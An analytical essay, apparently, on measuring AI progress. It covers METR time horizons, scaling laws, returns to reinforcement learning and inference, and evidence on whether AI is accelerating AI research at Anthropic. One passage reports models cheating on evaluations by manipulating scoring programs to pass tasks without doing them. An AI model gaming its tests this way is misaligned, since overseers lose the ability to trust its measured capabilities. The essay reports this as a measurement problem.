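Todd had used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%, and had called the 80% figure a key test of whether progress was accelerating. METR's estimates for an early version were about half of each prediction. Six hours is still just inside METR's interval for the 80% estimate, so the result is evidence against an acceleration as large as Todd described but doesn't rule it out.

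### Where the measurement broke down in 2026

By spring 2026, the leading models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The expanded task set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Within weeks, METR (2026) described even this set as "now nearly saturated". Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

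A logistic curve can be estimated well only if the model usually solves some of the tasks and usually fails others. When almost no tasks lie beyond the horizon, the upper part of the curve depends on a few results, and small changes move the crossing point a long way. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, a spread of less than fivefold. For Opus 4.6 a few months later, the upper end of the interval was more than eleven times the lower end, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days.

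The estimates also became more sensitive to how the data were analyzed. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following chance variation too closely. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

Human completion times are uncertain too, but METR's main analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for tasks that few people had tried or that some had failed. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, as expected, since an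 error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the horizon would have grown faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

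Cheating did the most to make capability estimates unreliable. METR says a model cheats if it passes by exploiting the test, for instance by manipulating the scoring program, without doing the task. METR reviewed passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In June 2026, cheating made any single estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol meaningless. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

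None of the three approaches is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every run with cheating as a failure may underestimate its ability. Leaving those runs out could overestimate it, if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a passing score rather than the ability to do the task. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year and a half of progress at recent rates. The choice of figure could therefore make progress in mid-2026 appear to slow down or accelerate.

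### What METR did next

METR has since relied less on one number. It published no horizon for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Instead, METR (2026) tested the model over ten business days on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and another was to judge conceptual arguments. METR drafted the summary of the results, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

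Other software tests use much larger projects. In MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, estimates that the longest projects agents could complete would take a human weeks. Progress on such a task is easy to check, because the agent can compare its program's behaviour with the original's any number of times. In the same period, METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an opponent would do.

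*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's first broad update since its old tasks were no longer hard enough. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

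The update extends the scale to longer tasks, but paying enough professionals to spend weeks on each one is very expensive, so the scale relies more on estimates of how long a person would take. People also have to judge the results of open-ended tasks, and their standards may vary more than an automatic test's.

### How fast models improved on well-specified tasks

The ECI and the time horizon show AI capability rising at nearly the same rate. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that gives a doubling every 4.3 months. METR's own trend since 2023, measured on the 50% horizon, gives a doubling every 4.2 months. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the conversion comes from the same models and both measures include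 a good deal of coding. But the methods have different weaknesses, since errors in human completion times affect only the time horizon, and Epoch's choice and weighting of benchmarks affects only the ECI.

The evidence indicates that, for software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check, the length of task that the best models complete half the time grew around sevenfold a year until at least spring 2026. This estimate is quite uncertain, but even the low end of its range, fivefold a year, is faster than the trend before 2024. The evidence that rapid progress has continued since then comes mainly from the steady rise of the ECI and from METR's November update, and no measure that still works shows a clear slowdown.

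The current length of AI task horizons is much less certain than their growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The agents it tested also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Naam compared the benchmark trend with companies' records of their own research tasks, and calculates that the 80% horizon implied by the ECI is 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's records.

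## What additional computing power buys

Training compute for the leading models has grown roughly sixfold a year while their scores have risen. Researchers estimate how much the extra computing contributes by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recording how the error changes.

### The 2022 scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (mostly connection weights). The models read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that make up training text. One formula described the results well:

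L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and L is the average over many tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since several words can usually follow a passage. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

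Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model (N) and more text (D). The loss is lowest when N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), about 0.45, and D grows as compute to the power 0.55. Ten times the compute then allows a model 2.8 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Both reducible terms shrink by the same factor, 10^(−αβ/(α+β)) = 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, so the reducible part of the loss falls by about 30%.

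Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.86, a drop of only 4%, although the reducible part (the loss above 1.69) would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. The typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

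Additional compute improves a model less when it is badly divided between model size and training text. An OpenAI scaling law from 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Chinchilla used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, with a quarter as many parameters and more training text, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

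The published fit had mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 240 training runs off a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula, obtaining exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. With the corrected exponents, tenfold compute cuts the reducible error by about 34%. Halving that error takes about 50 times the compute, compared with about 90 times on the published values. If compute grew sixfold a year, developers would reach a 50-fold increase in a little over two years and a 90-fold increase in about two and a half.

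Both fits are now dated, because they cover only the pre-training of models that are small by today's standards and leave out reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses to answer. On one collection of training runs, a newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly had smaller prediction errors than the 2022 form, and in one test that extrapolated far beyond the fitted data, its error was less than a sixth as large. The evidence for smooth but shrinking gains is stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent.

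### Why equal gains cost more and more

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people have misread these scaling laws as good news. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the 2020 law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a second halving would take another factor of a million and that a third would probably be out of reach.

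He makes the same point about whole models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was perceptibly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. This can be hard to see on charts because they often show compute on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each equal gain requires a constant multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

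Ord correctly calculates that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute under the 2020 formula, but that formula has no floor, so it treats the whole loss as removable. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of text itself. Only the reducible part reflects the model's performance, and halving that part still takes a large increase in compute, by a factor of 50 to 90.

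Whether the price is too steep depends on what the halving is worth, which neither law measures. Ord accepts this, noting that enthusiasts for scaling saw a lot of room to increase spending, and that companies could afford even a thousandfold increase if the resulting system replaced much of human labour. Financial returns might rise much faster than technical measures do. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of Ord's essays, one reader points to OpenAI's version of this argument, which relies on revenue from computing paying for more computing. That argument rests on revenue figures and can't be tested with a scaling law. Ord's claim that each additional unit of compute yields less progress is well supported, but it doesn't show that the spending is a mistake.

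### Reinforcement learning and inference

Since late 2024, developers have also put more computing power into reinforcement learning and into inference for reasoning models. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from each, mainly using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models.

On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In a chart that combines o1 and o3, scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which supports this estimate. Ord concludes that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times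 as much.

Whether gains come from training or from longer reasoning matters because inference is a recurring cost. When Ord compared an early reasoning model from Anthropic with the ordinary model it probably came from, he found that reinforcement learning had raised scores only a little for answers of the same length. Most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which makes each answer cost about 30 times as much.

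Early reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain because developers had used so little of it. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on pre-training and spends $3 billion a year on answering users. Increasing its reinforcement learning spending from $10 million to $100 million costs $90 million and gives the same performance with a third as many tokens, which could save $2 billion a year. But if the developer already spends $1 billion on reinforcement learning, the next tenfold increase costs another $9 billion for the same saving. It would need more than four years to recover that, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

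xAI's own chart suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this second situation in July 2025. Ord, writing that November, thought the other leading developers were close to it. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from a further 10- or 100-fold increase, and then an end to cheap gains. He also estimated that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, though he calls this an educated guess, and it relies partly on experiments with board games.

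His evidence is thin in places. The original o1 charts had no numbers on the compute axis, OpenAI published training curves for only one kind of test, and a percentage score is a poor unit for comparing gains. Other companies keep their curves confidential. The ECI rose as fast in the year after GPT-5 as it had before, so the slowdown he expected had not appeared by September 2026. He could still be right, because he allowed for another jump or two and outsiders cannot tell how much reinforcement learning went into the newer models.

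Ord also argued that agents' rising time horizons might depend on rising costs. He saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of their work was growing exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion when it compared the costs of AI and people doing the same work. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50% horizon had not increased from one frontier model to the next. Among tasks the models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. When Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

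These results are more compatible than they first appear. More inference can improve a given model's performance at a steep price, while the next model does the same task with less inference. Redwood's finding makes it unlikely that higher spending per task produced most of the growth in time horizons, but it does not affect Ord's comparison of inference with reinforcement learning.

### Test scores that flatten

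Two papers from the end of 2025 present flattening test scores as evidence that extra investment achieves little. Both use versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, against training compute. The curve flattens toward about 95%. He estimates that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 operations, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. He concludes that greater scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence, for which he uses a score of 90% as a rough proxy.

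The flattening in Shukla's curve comes mostly from his method. He chose an S-shaped curve and anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which are too few to show where a curve levels off. He tried other families of curves and found that they agreed at high compute, but the ones he names also level off. He also takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, although in their formula it applies to the number of parameters. When compute is divided well between parameters and training data, its exponent is about 0.15.

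*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark with annual spending on research and development. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that each improvement costs more than it used to, which he thinks is evidence against the idea that AI systems are starting to improve themselves.

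But scores must flatten as they approach 100%, even if ability keeps rising. Suppose a model scores 68% and each year's successor makes half as many mistakes. The scores will be 68%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, and the yearly gains will be 16, 8, 4 and 2 points. This looks much like the decline El Louadi reports, yet the models in the example improve at a constant rate. Dividing the shrinking gains by growing spending makes the decline look steeper without adding evidence about ability.

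*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. It compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed and who benefits only from better chips and methods. On any measure that has an upper limit and does not fall as compute grows, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing. On measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last or widen. In chess, for example, a program on a cheap phone now beats the world champion, so more computing power adds almost nothing to a program's win rate against people, but it can still make the program stronger against other programs.

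A benchmark score that has stopped rising can be the right measure of a model's value to some users, even though it is a poor measure of its ability. Someone who needs only correct answers to MMLU-level questions gains little from a model that scores 98% instead of 96%, so Shukla's advice to work on using existing models better makes sense for them. But the higher-scoring model may be much more useful to someone who wants it to carry out hundreds of steps unsupervised.

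### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain why with a short calculation. Suppose a task has H steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is p × p × p and so on, or p^H. The length at which the model succeeds half the time follows from setting this equal to 0.5:

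p^H = 0.5

H × ln(p) = ln(0.5)

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times longer because the model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step. Going from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the length, and the next doubling takes another quarter of a point. Accuracy per step would therefore look almost flat on a chart while the length of completed tasks grew exponentially.

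To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models an easy task that required no knowledge or planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words with a number for each, and had to look up words one after another and keep a running total of their numbers. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment, which answered without writing out any reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones.

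Models that reason before answering did far better. When given many words at once and required to succeed at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%. That difference would hardly show on an ordinary test, but GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long as Claude could.

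The assumption of independent errors fails in several ways. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, ordinary models made more mistakes later, and larger ones were just as vulnerable. Reasoning models did not have this problem. The formula therefore overestimates how long a task ordinary models can finish. It can also underestimate this length for a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, if those mistakes are reversible. Steps in real work also differ in difficulty, and if a model can't do one necessary step at all, greater accuracy on the others won't help.

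METR's results offer a rough check. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's model of agents' failures, which assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. This is the same calculation with minutes in place of steps. It implies that an AI model's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) of its 50% horizon, or about 32%. For METR's models from late 2025 and early 2026, the share was between 10% and 23%. Given how well they did on long tasks, they failed on short ones more often than constant, independent errors would suggest. One would expect this if some tasks are hard for a model at any length, which also fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others.

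Even where the calculation holds, returns to compute still diminish. Fogelson and colleagues show that, when errors are rare, the error rate should fall roughly in proportion to the reducible loss. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, but requires about 90 times the training compute on the 2022 values. Ten times the compute lengthens the task by about 40%. Training compute has recently grown about sixfold a year, which would lengthen it by about a third. By comparison, METR's 50% time horizon has grown around sevenfold a year.

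An imprecise exponent can't explain the gap between a third and sevenfold, since the corrected fit gives nearly the same answer. Growth in pre-training compute, as the 2022 law describes it, can explain only a small part of the rise in time horizons. The rest must come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better data and methods, or gains on long tasks that the average loss doesn't capture. Sinha and colleagues are right that small gains in accuracy can be valuable, but their argument doesn't show that bigger training runs produced the recent gains.

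### Capability points per dollar

The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose from about $410 billion in 2025 to about $730 billion planned for 2026. If the index gains 15 points in each year, dividing progress by spending gives 3.7 points per $100 billion in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026, a fall of 44%, but this calculation ignores the complications above.

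Capability points per dollar fall because the gain stays constant while spending grows. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that a capability index built the same way as the ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Whenever spending grows exponentially, points per dollar will fall even if every tenfold increase is as useful as the last.

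The choice of unit can reverse the result. If the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, a 15-point gain would multiply the horizon by eight. The table applies this to a hypothetical model that starts with a horizon of one hour.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $410 billion | $730 billion |
| Gain in ECI points | 15 | 15 |
| Points per $100 billion | 3.7 | 2.1 |
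| Gain in time horizon | 7 hours (from 1 to 8) | 56 hours (from 8 to 64) |
| Hours per $100 billion | 1.7 | 7.7 |

Progress per dollar falls by almost half when measured in index points but rises about four and a half times when measured in hours, even though the models and the spending are the same. The index has no natural unit, so nothing about it makes points the better measure. Someone who pays for long tasks might prefer hours, but each extra hour at the 80% horizon isn't necessarily worth the same.

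The spending figure is as problematic as the index. Most of the money pays for computing that serves customers, and some of it has nothing to do with generative AI. If the four companies doubled their capacity because twice as many people used the same models, points per dollar would halve even though the returns to training had not changed. A more useful ratio would compare a model's gain with the computing used to develop it, including failed experiments but not the computing used to answer users. Developers rarely publish those amounts.

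## Whether faster progress comes from spending, better methods or AI itself

Growth in training compute explains only part of the recent gains, so better methods must account for much of the rest. Developers find better methods by paying researchers and running experiments, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. Progress will slow when budgets stop growing if most of it comes from spending, but it could continue or even accelerate on a fixed budget if AI is speeding up the research.

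### Estimating algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach it. If a 2024 model needed 10^24 operations and a 2026 model needed 10^23, methods improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Published estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared over 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

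The 60-fold estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and it concerns matching a score that another model has already reached. Later developers can do this with far less compute because they can train a small model on a large one's answers, choose data that suits the tests and avoid the first developer's mistakes. These advantages help much less with reaching a new score.

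The share of progress attributed to spending depends largely on which estimate of improvement in methods one uses. Training compute for leading models grows about sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the combined growth if methods improve threefold a year, but only 30% if they improve sixtyfold. Neither estimate fits today's leading models well, since the lower one stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, and the higher one applies to scores that some model has already reached.

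Spending and methods also depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but small-scale tests of individual innovations accounted for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so a developer with a small budget would have gained much less from the switch.

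The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, measures the effect of better methods more directly because the hardware and the task stay the same. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold speed-up in about two years, or nearly sixfold a year. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speed-up is about 350 successive 1% gains, so the labour would have cost less than $900,000. Large models probably improve more slowly for the same effort, because nobody can afford to retrain them hundreds of times to test small changes.

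### The price of a fixed capability

Customers see algorithmic progress mainly as lower prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To exclude these effects, the researchers looked only at open models, which many companies can run and sell at close to cost, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. That is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, although theirs concerns training models rather than running them.

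The price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises, because newer models often write much more before they answer. The example below uses invented prices and a model that writes 30 times as much, the ratio Ord found for an early reasoning model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $3 |
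| Chance of success | 10% | 60% |
| Cost per completed task | $10 | $5 |

The price per token falls by 90%, the cost of an attempt triples, and the cost of a completed task halves. The last figure holds only if the user can recognise a failure for free. If checking each attempt takes $20 worth of someone's time, a completed task costs $210 with the older model and about $38 with the newer one. Reliability then matters far more than the token price, so token prices can greatly overstate or understate what a customer gains.

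### The research equation

Economists who study innovation use a simple equation for how quickly research produces ideas:

growth of ideas = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which here means the efficiency of AI methods. R is the research input, including researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster ideas come when research input rises. It is usually below 1 because larger teams duplicate some work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

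If λ is 0.5, four times the research input doubles the pace, since 4^0.5 = 2. But A then grows faster, so A^(−β) shrinks faster, and the pace falls back unless research input keeps rising. To keep ideas growing at a constant rate, R has to grow β/λ times as fast as A.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Transistor density on computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On average, each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the one before, which implies that β/λ is about 0.2.

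If the ratio for chips also held for AI methods, research input would have to grow by about 25% a year to keep efficiency tripling annually. Sustaining twice that pace, a ninefold gain each year, would require growth of about 55% a year. A company could achieve 25% growth by hiring, but 55% would be harder to keep up for long without AI doing some of the work. The true ratio for AI research might be higher or lower than the one for chips.

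### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages listing the data they could examine, including test scores of unreleased models, headcount, training compute and the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

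METR's main statistical evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Drawing also on interviews and other data, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

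The confidence interval does not cover every source of doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first possibility matters because the estimate divides the recent rate of progress by the earlier one. For example, if the index rose 19 points a year after October 2025, the acceleration would be 1.9-fold if the earlier rate was 10 points a year, but 1.4-fold if it was 13.6.

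The estimate also relies on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Adding recent internal models is reasonable if METR dates every model the same way. Dating old models by their release and new ones by the end of training would make progress look faster than it was, because companies usually finish training a model some time before releasing it.

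METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI mostly assisted people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

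Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and could show others how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for the benchmark estimate than for the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

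### Spending and other inputs as a rival explanation

Higher spending could still explain faster progress even if training compute is not growing faster. A developer can also hire more researchers, buy more data or give its researchers more compute for experiments, all of which raise R in the research equation without enlarging the final training run. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* names increased hiring as another possible cause. METR had headcount data, so it presumably considered hiring, but Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms.

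A rough calculation shows how large these other inputs would have to be. Suppose growth in training compute had been supplying between a third and a half of progress and continued at the same rate. For the overall pace to double, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If the pace of finding better methods rises in proportion when staff and experiment compute grow together, both would need to be 2.5 to 3 times as large as their earlier trend would have made them. Anthropic's rapid growth could explain an acceleration only to the extent that it exceeded the earlier trend, because the company was already growing quickly before October 2025.

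Companies could also speed up progress for a while by moving existing compute to better uses. A company that moves a tenth of its compute into a neglected kind of training, as reinforcement learning once was, can improve its models quickly without using more compute overall. This works only until that kind of training is no longer neglected.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals by copying published methods or hiring people who know unpublished ones, which would fit the steady rise in the best public ECI score. This explanation fits less well if Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of everything other companies have released. But rivals may have stronger unreleased models too, so public scores cannot show who is ahead.

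Several kinds of data would help decide between these explanations. Anthropic could publish the growth of its research staff, experiment compute and data spending before and after October 2025, as ratios if the amounts are confidential. Other developers could report the same index for their internal models. If AI assistance is the main cause, companies that use it just as heavily should also have sped up. The most direct test would be to have randomly chosen research teams work with an older model for some weeks. Comparing their results with those of other teams would show how much the newest AI contributes when hiring, compute and the stock of ideas are the same. Such an experiment could slow a company's research while its competitors move ahead, and a few weeks might be too short to show an effect on important discoveries.

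### Developers' own measures

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and its August risk report described the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga (2026). This share is a poor measure of research speed because a model can write nearly all the code while people still decide what to build, wait for experiments and interpret the results. It also cannot exceed 100%, so it will soon stop rising even if AI's contribution keeps growing.

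The amount of code is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what this implies for a researcher's total effective output. Assuming that each line was as useful and as concise as before, he found a gain from coding agents of more than twofold in every economic model he tried. In the simplest models, output is proportional to code raised to the power of coding's share in research. If that share is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality looks especially weak, since AI-written code can be longer than a person's code for the same purpose, and easier coding encourages people to build things they would previously have skipped.

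Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated, which shows that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index covers all research, not only code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. In thezvi's article, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausibly by the end of that year. Six months of data is too little to show much about the shape of the curve, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

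Staff estimates are the most dramatic figures and probably the least reliable. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, The Indian Express reports. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

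The NanoGPT speedrun allows a small independent check. METR gave six models a highly optimised version of the program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement, and above which paying a person gives better value. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original. These agents worked alone and are weaker than Anthropic's newest internal models, so the result does not contradict METR's later findings about AI assistance. It shows that models which wrote most of a company's code could still be poor at finding new methods by themselves.

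### How much faster the researchers must be

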